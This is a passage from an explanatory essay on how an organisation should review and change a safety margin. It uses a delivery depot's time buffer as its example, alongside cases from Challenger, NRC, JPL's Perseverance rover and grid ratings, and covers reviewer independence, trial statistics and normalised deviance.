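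The evidence should include the runs on which nobody changed the margin, along with the weather, the forecast and the minutes left on arrival. If 34 of the 40 overrides came on clear days, the manager might cut the margin to 20 minutes in clear weather and keep it at 30 otherwise. She also needs to know why her predecessor chose 30. The NRC had old hearings to search for the reasons behind its 2 per cent allowance, but a depot may have no such records.

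Somebody who doesn't benefit from the smaller margin should then review the case. The Rogers Commission found that nobody invited a safety representative to the teleconference on the evening before the Challenger launch, and that the team that made the key decisions during the countdown didn't include one either. A reviewer should see the whole series of overrides and ask whether anyone would approve the latest one if it were the first request. This counters the habit of comparing each risk only with the last one accepted. The reviewer also needs the authority to refuse, because otherwise a determined manager can proceed anyway.

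The next step is a trial on a few routes, with its length fixed in advance. If the manager accepts a 5 per cent risk, 59 runs with no late van put the 95 per cent upper bound on the risk just under 5 per cent. But a margin with a true risk of 1 per cent would pass this test only 55 per cent of the time. A trial of 93 runs can allow one late van and still meet the bound, and the same margin would pass it 76 per cent of the time. The depot shouldn't extend a trial just because the first result was disappointing, since repeated attempts make a bad margin more likely to pass.

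When harm is rare and severe, no practical trial is long enough, so reviewers have to rely on measured distance from the limit, near misses, physical tests and an understanding of how the failure would happen. They can also hold back anything still untested. When JPL installed an update to Perseverance's driving software in August 2025, engineers had not finished testing it because they had taken motors from the test rover on Earth for another experiment. JPL kept the new driving features switched off until their tests were complete.

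Before the new value takes effect, the manager should write down what would bring the old one back, such as two late vans in a month, and who may restore it without a meeting. Keeping a change reversible can have drawbacks. Waldram points out that supporting two planning methods indefinitely would have required extra training, caused more confusion and increased the risk of sending wrong commands to the rover. Returning to an old number is much easier than returning to an old planning system, so a depot can keep the old value available for longer.

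### Automatic adjustment or continued override

Automatic adjustment works best when the planner can measure the uncertainty that the margin covers. Perseverance measures its own battery charge and temperatures, and a grid company can get an hourly temperature forecast. In such cases, software responds faster than a person, applies the same rule every time and restores the margin when conditions get worse. Waymo's outage updates to its cars work similarly.

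Adjusting a margin based only on past success is much riskier. Suppose the depot's software starts with a 30-minute margin and removes one minute after each punctual trip, while trip times have a standard deviation of 10 minutes. There is about a three in four chance that the first 15 trips are all punctual, which would cut the margin to 15 minutes and make the next trip about 50 times as likely to be late as the first. This is a form of normalised deviance. An adaptive conformal margin avoids this continual shrinking because it also grows after a miss, but it is unsuitable when one miss could kill somebody.

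Continuing to override the margin by hand makes sense when a condition is rare or the planner can't measure it, such as a pharmacist's promise to stay late. It also keeps a person aware that each exception carries a risk, at least until requests become so frequent that the person approves them by reflex. If a condition is common but hard to measure, the manager can approve a separate base value for it and have the dispatcher confirm that the condition holds.

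Automatic ratings still need some human overrides. Under Order 881, a grid company may temporarily use a different rating if it reasonably decides that safety or reliability requires one. It must record the reason and when the exception began and ended, so reviewers can see whether the same exception recurs.
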